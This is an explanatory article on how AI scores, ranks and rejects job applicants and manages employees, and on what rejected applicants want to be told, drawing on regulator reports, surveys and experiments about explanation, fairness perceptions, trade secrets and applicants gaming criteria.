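# Explaining AI-driven recruitment and human resource decisions to the people they affect

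## How does AI take part in decisions about applicants and employees, and what counts as explaining one?

AI-driven recruitment uses software in place of a recruiter's reading and judgement to find, assess and select job applicants. Employers use similar software to evaluate the work of existing staff, assign shifts and inform decisions on promotion, pay and dismissal. Explaining such a decision means saying how it was made, or why one person got the result they did.

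Computerised personnel systems became common in the 1970s. AI methods arrived in the field around the 2010s, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Most of these methods are forms of machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples. Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, followed in the 2020s.

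These decisions usually involve an affected person, who is the applicant or employee, and an employer, whose recruiters or managers use the system. Often there is also a vendor, the company that makes the system. The affected person will normally take questions to the employer, while the vendor holds most of the technical detail. Some vendors publish general descriptions of their products, but Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) noted in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* that outside researchers could see little of how the systems operate.

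### One application, from advert to rejection

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automation in their hiring, and published the results in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. An employer running a scheme of that size can use AI at any of the stages below, though employers differ widely in how many they automate.

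AI can affect recruitment before anyone applies. Job platforms choose which vacancies to show to which users. Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* that platforms recommend jobs to people and people to recruiters, and that a match succeeds only if both sides agree. Recruiters also search for candidates directly. A junior recruiter whom Li and colleagues interviewed in 2020 typed in a job title, and the software supplied related search terms. People who are never shown an advert, or who appear on the tenth page of a recruiter's search results, receive no rejection and so have no decision to ask about.

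Once the applicant uploads a CV, a parser breaks it into fields such as education, employers, dates and skills. Skills are harder to extract because people often imply them without listing them, or describe them in different words from the advert. Later stages may use only the parsed fields, so if the parser drops a job, the applicant can appear to have a career gap that is not in the original CV.

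Many employers begin applications with yes-or-no questions, which some call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or a qualification that the role requires. A disqualifying answer ends the application, and this is the easiest kind of rejection to explain. The ICO regards it as the enforcement of a fixed rule rather than a decision, because the software does not evaluate the candidate.

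Matching software then compares the CV with the job posting and estimates how well they fit. Mashayekhi and colleagues divide fit into suitability (skills, diplomas, years of experience) and preference, which on the recruiter's side may include personality or social connections. A system trained on recruiters' past clicks and messages can learn their preferences along with their judgements of skill, and the resulting score does not show which of the two raised it.

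Many firms then test applicants with written questions, recorded interviews or computer games. The games relate only indirectly to the job. The software records how a player handles problems or uncertainty and derives a mental ability or character trait from that behaviour. Such a result is an inference, a conclusion the system draws about a person from other data. The company with 10,000 applicants relies on such inferences because it asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment.

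In a one-way video interview, the applicant records answers to preset questions. Some employers in the UK inquiry scored transcripts of these answers for skills. Others evaluated the language, tone and content of speech to predict personality types. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection. Employers also use chatbots, mostly at first contact to check whether applicants meet minimum requirements.

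Finally, the system scores or ranks the application. According to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a high scorer may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while an applicant who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at the application.

### Scores, rankings and cut-offs

A score is the number a system gives a person. In the common "fit score", the recruiter chooses the qualities that suit the role and decides how much each counts. Suppose adaptability has a weight of 0.6 and resourcefulness 0.4, and a test rates an applicant at 70 and 50. The score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. Other systems learn their weights from data on past applicants or employees, and their formulas can be much more complex.

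A cut-off is the score below which the employer rejects applicants. If the cut-off is 65, an applicant who scores 62 misses it by three points. Nothing in the applicant's file explains why the cut-off is 65, and the employer may have chosen it to suit the number of interviews it can hold. A ranking compares applicants with each other. If the employer interviews the 500 highest scorers, a score of 62 may be enough one year and too low the next, even if the applicant has not changed. A full explanation of a rejection based on a ranking therefore has to include something about the other applicants.

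### Who decides, the software or the recruiter?

Most employers in the UK inquiry believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected people for the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* argues that many of them were wrong. Its test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

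One of the ICO's cases shows how a single process can produce both human and automated decisions. A tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the greens, opens some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager has made the decisions about the greens, but the rejections of the reds are in effect automated, even though a human clicked the button. In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. It does not accept experts' help in setting up the scoring model as meaningful involvement, because they gave it long before any particular applicant applied.

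This evidence is limited because the employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and it did not study what happened to applicants, but it is still directly relevant to explanation. If a manager only passes a score on, the reasons for the score are the reasons for the rejection. When a recruiter has weighed the score against other things, explaining the score explains only part of the decision, and the recruiter has to explain the rest. Applicants may not expect a decision to be partly automated. In focus groups for Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, which the ICO commissioned, participants tended to think of a decision as either human or fully automated.

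### Decisions about people already employed

Employers collect more data about people after hiring them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the term "algorithmic management" for software that wholly or partly automates a manager's tasks. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses in its survey of employers. Some tools instruct workers by setting schedules or assigning tasks and clients. Others monitor workers by tracking their location, working speed or the tone of their calls and emails. Evaluation tools set targets, maintain leaderboards, reward good performance and sanction poor performance, so they can affect workers' pay and whether they keep their jobs.

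Researchers have built more ambitious systems. Qin and colleagues describe models that use appraisals to identify "high-potential" staff, and models that combine profiles, appraisals and reporting lines to predict who will advance and who will leave. A forecast that someone is about to resign is again an inference, and it might affect that person's next promotion without any step they would recognise as a decision.

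### How common is it?

Official statistics show how many firms use AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. The share was higher when weighted by employment, at 32%, because large firms use AI more. In the European Union, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

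SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Some 39% had AI in their HR function, and 27% had it in recruiting, the most common area. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Since large employers also receive many of the applications, a job seeker probably encounters AI more often than the overall percentage suggests. However, the 27% includes work that does not assess applicants. In a later recap, SHRM (2026) listed writing job postings as a common use, alongside CV screening and candidate matching, so the figure does not give the share of employers whose software scores or rejects people.

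Figures on managing existing staff look much higher, mainly because the definition is wider. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one of the fifteen tools in the survey. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Many of these tools need not involve AI, and even a program that records working hours counts. Evaluation tools are rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance and 23% reported tools that reward good performance. Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews article *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, gives a lower figure, one in four, for decisions that affect employees' working lives. This measure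 is narrower than whether a firm has any such tool, and closer to the subject here.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in when they come, what they cover and whom they are for. An employer gives advance notice when it tells people, before using a system on them, that it will do so and how. Other explanations come after the result. A procedural explanation describes how the system and the whole decision process work, and is the same for everyone. An individual explanation accounts for one person's result. For the applicant with a score of 62, "we score your test for adaptability and resourcefulness, and reject scores below 65" is procedural, and the employer could have included it in the advert. "Your resourcefulness rating of 50 pulled your score below the cut-off" is individual, and the employer can give it only after the test.

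Employers' legal duties to explain automated decisions differ from country to country. In the UK, the ICO tells job seekers that employers should disclose automated decisions and explain how the tools work, and that a rejected person can ask how the employer reached the decision. The person can also ask for human review, in which someone with the authority and information to change the result reconsiders it. Most of the notices that the ICO examined fell short of this, containing only general information about the tools, a pointer to another company's privacy policy, or both. Many of the employers had not told candidates about automated decisions because they did not think they were making any.

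Recruiters and managers need explanations too. A recruiter can use the reasons for a score to judge whether it deserves any weight before the decision is made, whereas the applicant usually hears them afterwards. A colour label without reasons gives a busy recruiter little basis for disagreeing with it. Among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 27% told the OECD that they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations. These managers can hardly explain the results to their employees.

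### What an explanation is for

The simplest purpose is understanding: the applicant wants to know what happened. A couple of sentences about the score and the cut-off may do.

Applicants who hope to succeed next time need to know what they can change. Being told "your resourcefulness rating was low" gives them little to work on if the rating came from a game. Knowing about a missing certificate would be more useful, even if it lowered their score by less.

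To correct an error, the person has to see the data. If the CV parser lost a year of work, a list of the main reasons might mention "limited experience", and the applicant might accept this as a harsh judgement when it is a mistake. The applicant could find the mistake only by comparing the parsed record with the original CV. Someone who wants to challenge the decision needs to know which factors actually decided it, including those that nobody can change, whether a human weighed them, and who can reverse the result.

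Detecting discrimination usually requires information that no individual file contains. Suppose the 62 came from a test on which women score lower than equally capable men. Each woman's explanation could be fully accurate and look ordinary. Finding the pattern requires comparing results across groups of applicants, which a rejected person cannot do alone.

A single text rarely serves all these purposes, because they conflict. A message short enough to understand at a glance will leave out the parsed record. Advice on how to improve favours factors the person can change, and may omit the one that decided the case. Employers also have their own aims, such as keeping good candidates interested or avoiding a dispute, which may lead them to prefer a gentle letter to an informative one. Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

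### Fairness of outcome, process and treatment

Much of the research on explanations measures whether they make decisions seem fairer. Organisational psychologists divide this perceived fairness into parts. Distributive justice concerns whether the applicant got the result their qualifications deserved. Procedural justice concerns how the employer reached that result, for instance whether it applied the same criteria to everyone, used accurate information and allowed an appeal. Interactional justice concerns whether the employer treated the person with respect and candour.

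People can judge these parts of fairness differently. A rejected applicant may think the result wrong but the procedure sound, or accept the result but resent a curt automated email. Explanations further complicate measurement because many researchers count adequate information as part of personal treatment. If a questionnaire asks whether the employer explained its decision candidly, people who received an explanation will tend to give higher ratings, whatever they think of the decision. This can be hard to see in studies that report one overall fairness rating.

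All of these ratings measure perceived fairness, or how fair people judge a decision to be. A woman who took the test in the earlier example might rate it highly on every part if she received a clear description of the procedure and a courteous letter but never saw how women's scores compared with men's.

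## What do rejected applicants want to be told?

Researchers have developed many ways to explain automated decisions but have rarely asked rejected applicants what they would like to know. Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed people who had recently applied for jobs through FlexCareers, an Australian platform specialising in flexible work. FlexCareers emailed nearly 13,000 members, and 141 completed the survey. The questions were about job rejections in general and did not mention AI.

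Only 29% of respondents said that an employer had explained why their application failed. The question covered all their unsuccessful applications in the past year, and one explanation was enough to answer yes, so the share of rejections that came with a reason was probably lower. Of the 74 respondents who got no explanation and described how they felt about it, 60 gave negative answers, often using the words "frustrated" or "disappointed". Stock emails annoyed people too. One respondent objected to employers that say other candidates were a better fit without explaining why.

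Just over 40% said they would not apply again to an employer that gave no explanation. The survey did not ask the same people whether they would apply again after a rejection with reasons, so it does not show how much the missing explanation mattered. Some of them may avoid any employer that has turned them down.

### Choosing one thing to know

In the survey, 130 people first answered an open question about what an explanation should contain. Of these, 53% wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful, 27% how to improve, and 12% something about the other applicants, such as whether the job had gone to an internal candidate. Thirteen asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". One of them wanted employers to admit when an applicant's salary expectation was too high, and not to write "overqualified" when the problem was age.

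Respondents then chose which of seven kinds of content they would keep if they could have only one. Of the 133 who answered, 39% chose how their profile would need to change to improve their chances, 26% chose the main factors the employer used to distinguish between applicants, and 24% chose the characteristics of the successful applicants. The other 11% chose items such as their ranking or confirmation that someone had filled the position. Nobody chose the gender of the successful applicant.

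"Why was I unsuccessful?" came first when people used their own words, but improvement came first when they chose from a list. The list had no item asking why the person was unsuccessful. The closest item was the main factors, and an employer could give everyone the same answer to that. Improvement may therefore have come first partly because of how the list was worded.

The sample also prevents us from generalising the percentages to all rejected applicants. About 1% of the people invited took part, without any reward, and those with strong feelings about rejection had more reason to respond. Women made up 68% of visitors to the platform, and close to half of the respondents had more than 20 years of work experience. Since the survey did not record sex or age, nobody can check how closely the respondents resemble job seekers in Australia or elsewhere. Even within the sample, the difference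 between 26% and 24% is about three people. The survey does show that a number of people want personal reasons and that they want several different things.

### Matching the wishes to types of explanation

Olckers and colleagues point out that existing techniques can supply all three popular answers. People who want to improve need a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. In the earlier example, the applicant's ratings of 70 for adaptability (weight 0.6) and 50 for resourcefulness (weight 0.4) gave a score of 62, below the cut-off of 65. A resourcefulness rating of 57.5 would have raised the score to exactly 65.

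Feature attribution can identify the main factors by dividing a score among the facts that produced it. It needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. Suppose the average applicant rates 60 on both qualities and so scores 60. Our applicant's adaptability then added 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and their resourcefulness subtracted 0.4 × 10 = 4, which gives 62.

An employer can describe the successful applicants without analysing the rejected applicant's case. It can give summary statistics, such as the typical qualifications and years of experience of the people it invited to interview. These help the rejected applicant judge the competition, but they do not show which differences between that applicant and the successful ones mattered.

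The people who asked for the truth could still be disappointed. If the employer had already promised the job to an insider, all three explanations could describe the scoring correctly but leave out the real reason for the rejection.

### Why would so many pay nothing?

Survey respondents also said how much they would have paid for their ideal explanation of a past rejection. About 44% would have paid nothing, and only 25% would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars. This seems odd given how much they cared about getting an explanation.

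Olckers and colleagues found a possible reason for the zeros in the written comments. Respondents felt that the employer owed them a reply because of the hours they had spent on the application, and one called the idea of charging for feedback "idiotic". They may therefore have answered zero in protest. Olckers and colleagues describe buying an explanation as a possible "repugnant transaction", economists' term for a trade that people object to on moral grounds.

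The comments suggest that some respondents felt entitled, but they do not establish that this is why people answered zero. The paper does not count how many of the people who answered zero felt this way, and two of the comments it quotes about what employers owe applicants came from people willing to pay 10 dollars. A lack of money could also explain the zero answers, since one respondent remarked that people without a job have none to spare, and 40% of the sample was unemployed.

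Information can be useful even when people would pay little for it. In *Feedback, Confidence and Job Search Behavior*, Tekleselassie, Witte and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which job seekers learned how their ability compared with that of others. Those who had underrated themselves searched harder afterwards, while the overconfident did not change their behaviour. The feedback appeared to be worth its cost, but job seekers were not willing to pay enough to cover it.

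### What feedback does to self-regard

Rejected applicants who get the personal reasons they ask for may think less of themselves. Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett (1999), in *Explanations for selection decisions*, gave students scenarios in which an employer accepted or rejected them. Some explanations justified the decision, some described the procedure, and others contained personal information. Personal information generally made the process seem fairer and improved opinions of the organisation, but it worsened how students in the role of rejected applicants saw themselves. A sensitive tone strengthened both the benefits and the harm.

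Olckers and colleagues cite this paper and Schinkel, van Dierendonck and Anderson (2004), *The impact of selection encounters on applicants*, on rejected applicants who were told how their test scores compared with those of successful applicants. These applicants thought the process was fairer but thought less of themselves.

Later work partly repeats the finding. In the second of two studies in *Applicant reactions to rejection* (2011), performance feedback lowered rejected people's well-being, which is related to self-regard but distinct from it. The effect also depended on how people habitually explain what happens to them. Those with an optimistic style, who might blame a failure on bad luck or circumstances, felt better than others when they considered the result unfair.

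*Selection Fairness and Outcomes* (Schinkel, van Vianen and van Dierendonck, 2013) found something similar among real applicants, who answered questions before the interview and again after the outcome. Rejected applicants reported the highest well-being when they thought the outcome was unfair, a belief that lets them avoid treating the rejection as a judgement of their ability. The study measured opinions about fairness and did not test letters, but it suggests that a convincing reason could make rejected applicants feel worse by making it harder to see the outcome as unfair.

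Telling applicants how they compare with others may also be a poor way to give feedback. *Simulated job applicant test-taker reactions to rejection* (Feeney, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) studied 181 people who took a personality test in a simulated job application. Those who received only their own overall scores judged the feedback fairer than those who learned how they compared with others, and were more willing to recommend the organisation. This is compatible with the older result, since relative scores can seem fairer than no scores and still less fair than absolute ones. But when an employer ranks applicants, an absolute score cannot fully explain why someone missed the shortlist.

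Rejected applicants may find it easier to read about the person hired than about how they ranked themselves. Gilliland, Groth and colleagues (2001), in *Improving applicants' reactions to rejection letters*, tested three kinds of letter in two scenario studies and a field experiment. One kind described the qualifications of the person hired, another blamed outside conditions for a hiring freeze, and the third defended the selection process as appropriate. The results favoured the first two.

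Some reasons can also do more damage than giving no reason. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) reports a field experiment at a staffing company in which women were less likely than men to apply again after a rejection. The gap almost disappeared when the company gave no reason, or gave "fit" rather than "quality" as the reason. The experiment measured what people did, whereas the 40% in the Australian survey were predicting their own behaviour. However, the result concerns the difference between women and men, and does not show that giving no reason kept more applicants overall.

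### When software may have made the decision

In 2025, 33 job seekers discussed automated decisions in Revealing Reality's UK focus groups and raised questions that the Australian survey did not ask. They wanted to know when employers used such systems, what the systems measured, what data went into them and how much human oversight they had. Several wanted to know this before applying, so that they could decide whether to go ahead. One graduate had played a game that involved pumping up virtual balloons and could not tell whether it measured a skill.

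Much of what participants wanted was advance notice and an explanation of the process, but they also wanted personal feedback. Some applicants for entry-level jobs wanted to learn how to perform well against the software, while graduates and more senior applicants mostly supported openness on principle. A minority, often people less confident with technology, feared that openness would reward those who are good at gaming the system. Many admitted that they would probably never look for the information they wanted, which is a reason to put it in the job advert or application form rather than in a separate policy.

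In two larger surveys from 2026, job seekers gave about equal weight to explanation and human review. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026) surveyed 2,950 job seekers in five countries. Among those in the United States, 39% wanted a clear explanation of what the AI measures, 38% wanted confirmation that a person reviews its output before a decision, and 46% wanted the option of a human interview. In PeopleScout's *Inside Candidate Experience 2026 Infographic* (2026), clear feedback after a rejection scored 4.17 out of 5 for importance, and guaranteed human review scored 4.12. Both publishers have an interest in the subject because Greenhouse sells hiring software to employers and PeopleScout sells them recruitment services.

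Job seekers who had to choose between hiring systems cared much more about having a human make the final decision than about getting an explanation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed at random in six respects, including how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected. Offering a "meaningful explanation" raised the chance that a respondent chose a system by 12.8 percentage points, so systems with an explanation were chosen about 56% of the time and systems without one about 44%. Having a human make the final decision, instead of AI alone, raised the chance by 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

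Part of the disagreement comes from the question format. People can rate everything on a list as important, but they have to give something up when choosing between two systems. The questions also differ in what they asked about. PeopleScout asked about human review, and the closest equivalent in the experiment, a human re-review after rejection, was worth 15.6 points, not much more than explanation. The large preference was for having a human make the initial decision.

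Respondents did not value an explanation more when the imaginary systems made more mistakes, so they apparently wanted it for more than catching errors. But Wang and colleagues did not specify what the "meaningful explanation" would contain. Respondents may have pictured a list of factors, advice on how to improve or something else. The choices were also hypothetical, and the features required no time or effort from the applicant.

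Many applicants have to guess whether software rejected them. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,918 candidates and found that 52% believed AI screened their information, while 26% trusted it to evaluate them fairly. According to Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder, half of US job seekers had received at least one rejection without human feedback in the past year, and 63.8% of this group believed AI was responsible. Only 9.7% of all respondents recalled an employer clearly disclosing its use of AI to them. Among US candidates in Greenhouse's survey who had completed an AI interview, 51% never received an outcome or were still waiting for one. Fortune (2026) noted that there was no comparable figure for human interviewers, who also leave applicants without an answer.

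Rejection might hurt applicants' self-esteem less if they know that software made the decision. *"Why Always Me?"* (Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, 2025) found that people brooded more and blamed themselves more after a rejection by a human than after one by an algorithm, although their immediate emotions were similar. A participant in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), a small study of an AI system that gives job seekers feedback on their prospects, said they would not take an unfair answer personally if it came from AI. Giving applicants detailed personal reasons might remove this benefit. The rejection-letter experiments varied the reasons given, and *"Why Always Me?"* compared human with algorithmic rejection, so neither shows how people react when an algorithm rejects them and describes their weaknesses.

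Some applicants would also want to respond to the reasons they receive. In Wilson (2026), *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky argues that telling people about AI does not settle what happens when the system misjudges them. He proposes that the tool explain why someone seems unsuitable and let that person respond before the decision becomes final. An applicant whose CV the software had misread could then correct the error while the job was still open.

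## What should an explanation say about how the system works?

A procedural explanation is useful only if it is specific. The employer in the earlier example scores adaptability and resourcefulness and rejects anyone below 65. Suppose its privacy notice contains this sentence: "We may use innovative technologies, including AI, to help our recruitment team find the best candidates." That may be true, but an applicant cannot tell from it whether software will assess them, what it will look at or whether it can reject them. The employer could write this instead:

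> After you apply, we will send you a 20-minute online test. Software rates your answers for adaptability and resourcefulness, each from 0 to 100. Adaptability makes up 60% of your score and resourcefulness 40%. If you score below 65, we will reject your application without anyone reading it, unless you ask for someone to read it. If you score 65 or more, a recruiter will read your CV and will not see your score.

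The precise version is still short, and an applicant can act on every sentence in it. A complete procedural explanation would also cover where the data come from and whether the test works.

| Item | What the employer could say | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The test decides whose CV we read. | Decide whether to apply, and how seriously to take the test |
| Data and sources | We use your test answers and nothing from social media. The vendor developed the scoring on 3,000 earlier test takers. | Look for errors, or object to a source |
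| What the system measures | Adaptability and resourcefulness | Judge whether these matter for the job, or ask for another format if a disability would affect the result |
| How facts become a score | 60% adaptability, 40% resourcefulness | Check the sum and see what counts most |
| Weight of the score | Pass or fail at this stage, and nothing afterwards | Know how much harm a low score does |
| Cut-off | 65, which lets through about as many people as we can interview | See how close they came, and that the limit reflects interview places |
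| The human's part | Nobody reads applications below 65 unless the applicant asks. | Decide whether to request human review |
| Evidence | How well scores have predicted performance in this job | Judge whether the test deserves any weight |

An applicant can know how the factors in a score are weighted without knowing how much the score counts in the decision. For example, they may know that adaptability makes up 60% of the score but not whether the score alone determines the decision or is one of five things a recruiter considers.

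An explanation should also say exactly what the human does. "A human makes the final decision" can describe a recruiter who considers every applicant with the software's advice, or one who sees only the applicants the software has let through. When Wang and colleagues described these as separate arrangements in an experiment with US job seekers, respondents preferred the one in which AI only makes suggestions, though by just 3 percentage points.

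Evidence is the hardest item to write well. The phrase "scientifically validated" doesn't tell applicants how strong the evidence is or whom it covers. Suppose the employer reports a correlation of 0.25 between test scores and managers' ratings a year later, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.25 gives about 0.06, so differences in scores account for roughly 6% of the variation in ratings. That might help an employer choosing among thousands of people, but it is little help in predicting how one applicant who scored 62 would perform. The employer also has ratings only for people it hired, all of whom scored at least 65, so it has not observed how people below that cut-off perform in the job.

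### Does more detail make applicants more accepting?

Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Nottingham and Oxford built a mock recruitment site called Algorithm Playground. In August 2020, 110 participants rated the recruitment sites they had used. They then chose a job advert on the mock site and saw how algorithms with different criteria ranked fictional applicants. One algorithm put job experience first and education second. The site explained how each algorithm worked and why it had produced its ranking. Participants then rated the mock site.

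Ogunniye, Legastelois and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding User Perceptions of Trustworthiness in E-recruitment Systems*, report an average fairness rating of 3.63 out of 5 for the familiar sites and 4.15 for the mock site. Trustworthiness rose from 3.81 to 4.13. Transparency rose from 3.82 to 3.98, which was not statistically significant, although the abstract lists transparency among the gains. This may be because the question asked whether the site was "open and transparent in handling users' needs" rather than whether people could see how the ranking worked. When asked more directly, 82.8% agreed that they understood what the algorithms were doing.

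The study cannot show that the explanations caused the higher ratings, because nobody used the mock site without them. Participants compared real sites, where some may have had bad experiences, with a demonstration where they had nothing to lose. In the questionnaire, 81.8% agreed that the explanations increased their trust and 22.7% agreed that the explanations decreased it, so at least 4.5% agreed with both. Some participants may therefore have agreed with any statement they were given.

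Two experiments by Markus Langer, Cornelius König and colleagues at Saarland University in Germany give better evidence on the level of detail, because they randomly varied what people read. Students imagined that an employer had invited them to an online interview, then watched a video of such an interview. In it, a virtual character questioned an applicant, detected that she was nervous and tried to calm her.

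The earlier experiment, reported in *Information as a double-edged sword* (Langer, König and Fitili, 2017), involved 120 students. One group learned only that a virtual character would conduct the interview. The other group also read that the program would analyse facial expressions, gestures and voice, and that it could infer traits such as extraversion from speech. The detailed text raised transparency ratings from about 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5, and its readers felt that the employer was treating them more openly. Yet both groups rated the employer's attractiveness at 2.8 on average.

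Langer and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. The detailed text made students feel better informed and more openly treated, and students who felt this way liked the employer more. But among students who felt equally informed and openly treated, those who had read the details liked the employer less. The researchers could randomise the text but not the feelings, so separating the two effects depends on a statistical model. Students who read that the interview analysis helped to assess job fit also did not rate the interview as any more relevant to the job.

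The detailed text had mixed what the program analyses with why the employer uses it. In *Spare me the details*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) separated the two. They divided 124 students into four equal groups. The "what" text listed things such as eye movements, smiles, nodding, pitch and pauses. The "why" text gave reasons, for example that inferring personality could help assess a candidate's fit for the job.

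| What students read | Fairness (1 to 5) | Privacy concerns (1 to 7) | Emotional creepiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.72 | 4.38 | 3.37 |
| "What" only | 2.31 | 5.07 | 4.08 |
| "Why" only | 3.00 | 4.49 | 3.00 |
| Both | 2.81 | 4.85 | 3.83 |

Students who read only what the program analysed gave the lowest fairness rating and had the most privacy concerns. Adding the reasons raised the fairness rating to about the level of the group that read neither text, but much of the unease remained. With 31 students in each group, small differences such as 2.72 against 2.81 mean little. No group that read a text found the employer significantly more attractive than the group that read neither.

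Basch and Melchers (2019) had more encouraging results with a different sort of explanation. In *Fair and Flexible?!*, they showed 203 working adults an email inviting them to a one-way video interview, followed by screenshots of one. Some versions of the email explained that all applicants would get the same questions, in the same order and with the same time to answer, and that the employer would judge them by the same criteria. This raised the average fairness rating from about 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5, a moderate effect. Other versions explained that applicants could do the interview whenever and wherever it suited them, which made it seem easier to use but did not significantly change how fair it seemed.

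These emails described only advantages and did not mention AI. They said the recordings would be evaluated by "us", meaning the employer. The experiment therefore shows that a good reason can improve opinions of an unpopular format, but not how people would react to a full account of automated scoring. An employer could also send the same email about an interview that had no predictive value.

### Why more information can lower acceptance

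A 2009 meta-analysis by Truxillo and colleagues, which both research teams cite, found that explaining ordinary selection tests generally improves applicants' reactions. Automated interviews may differ because describing them raises concerns that applicants had not considered. Applicants who know only that the interview is online may assume that the employer has chosen a sensible tool, while those who read a list of facial movements start to wonder who will see the recording and what a smile has to do with the job.

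Langer and colleagues draw on fairness theory, a psychological account in which people judge a procedure partly by asking whether the employer should have done things differently. The "what" text raises this question without answering it, while the "why" text offers an answer.

Length may matter too. Students who read both texts in the 2021 experiment gave the lowest ratings for transparency, although the differences were not significant. In an earlier study by Lahuis, Perreault and Ferguson (2003), a short statement that a test was relevant to the job made the test seem fairer than a detailed account of how the employer had established its relevance did.

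Another possibility, less flattering to employers, is that the students understood the details and disliked the practice. Face and gesture analysis is an intrusive way to choose staff, and the same amount of detail about a routine test of spreadsheet skills might have bothered nobody. The explanation is useful to an applicant who withdraws after learning that software will judge their smile.

Acceptance is therefore a poor test of what an employer should disclose, because these results would lead employers who wrote whatever made applicants most comfortable to give reasons and leave out the facts. Langer and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might need to require information that does not serve employers' short-term interests. The experiments can still help an honest employer decide how to present the information. It can put the reason for each measurement next to the measurement, start with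 a short version, and let applicants open the rest if they want it.

### The objection from trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Vendors spend money collecting data, writing test questions and adjusting their software, and a rival who learned the details could copy the product without that expense. An employer that buys the software may also have agreed not to disclose how it works.

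The objection applies strongly to publishing source code, or a scoring key that gives the points for each answer, but only weakly to most of what an applicant needs to know. The employer decides how much the score counts, where the cut-off lies and who reads the applications, and a rival vendor gains nothing by learning that the cut-off is 65. Nobody can rebuild a test from knowing that its scores correlate at 0.25 with later performance.

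The employer chose the fit score's 60% and 40% weights itself, so it can publish them without revealing any of the vendor's confidential information. Disclosure is harder when a model has learned thousands of weights from data, because publishing them would let others copy the vendor's product and give an applicant almost no useful information. The employer could instead list the main inputs in order of importance, and an auditor, regulator or court could examine the weights in confidence.

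Secrecy can also leave the employer uninformed. If a vendor will not tell the employer what a test measures, the employer cannot explain the test to applicants or judge whether it suits the job. The time to insist on this information is before signing the contract.

### The objection that applicants will game the criteria

Applicants who know the selection criteria can tailor their applications to them. *Strategic Classification* (2015), a theoretical paper on scoring people who adapt to how they are scored, notes that organisations often give this as a reason for keeping their rules secret. It defines gaming as using methods that break no rule but bring an unintended advantage.

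Applicants may respond to a published criterion by gaming it or by improving. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the result but not the quality the employer cares about, from improvement, which changes both. An applicant who learns to use a spreadsheet because the advertised job requires it has improved, while one who lies about having "advanced spreadsheet skills" on a CV is gaming the criterion.

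Some cosmetic changes make the score more accurate. Suppose the matching software looks for "cash handling" and an experienced shop worker has written "looked after the tills". Changing the phrase lets the software find a skill the applicant already has. Without an explanation, only people who know how such software works will think to make the change.

The harm done by telling applicants what a system assesses depends on how the employer measures it. Learner drivers know what the examiner will look for, and practising it makes them better drivers, whereas someone who memorises an eye chart can pass the test without seeing any better. An employer can tell applicants that it will test their spreadsheet skills, and even show them a practice task, without releasing the actual questions.

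Secrecy is also less protective than it looks. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) repeats a warning from the 2015 paper that rules can leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the results. The fit score shows how easily this can happen. One applicant has ratings of 70 and 50 and a score of 62, and another has ratings of 60 and 80 and a score of 68. If they compare notes, they have two equations:

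70a + 50b = 62

60a + 80b = 68

The only solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, which are the secret weights. Real systems usually have more inputs and may show applicants less, but online forums and coaching companies can pool the experiences of far more than two applicants.

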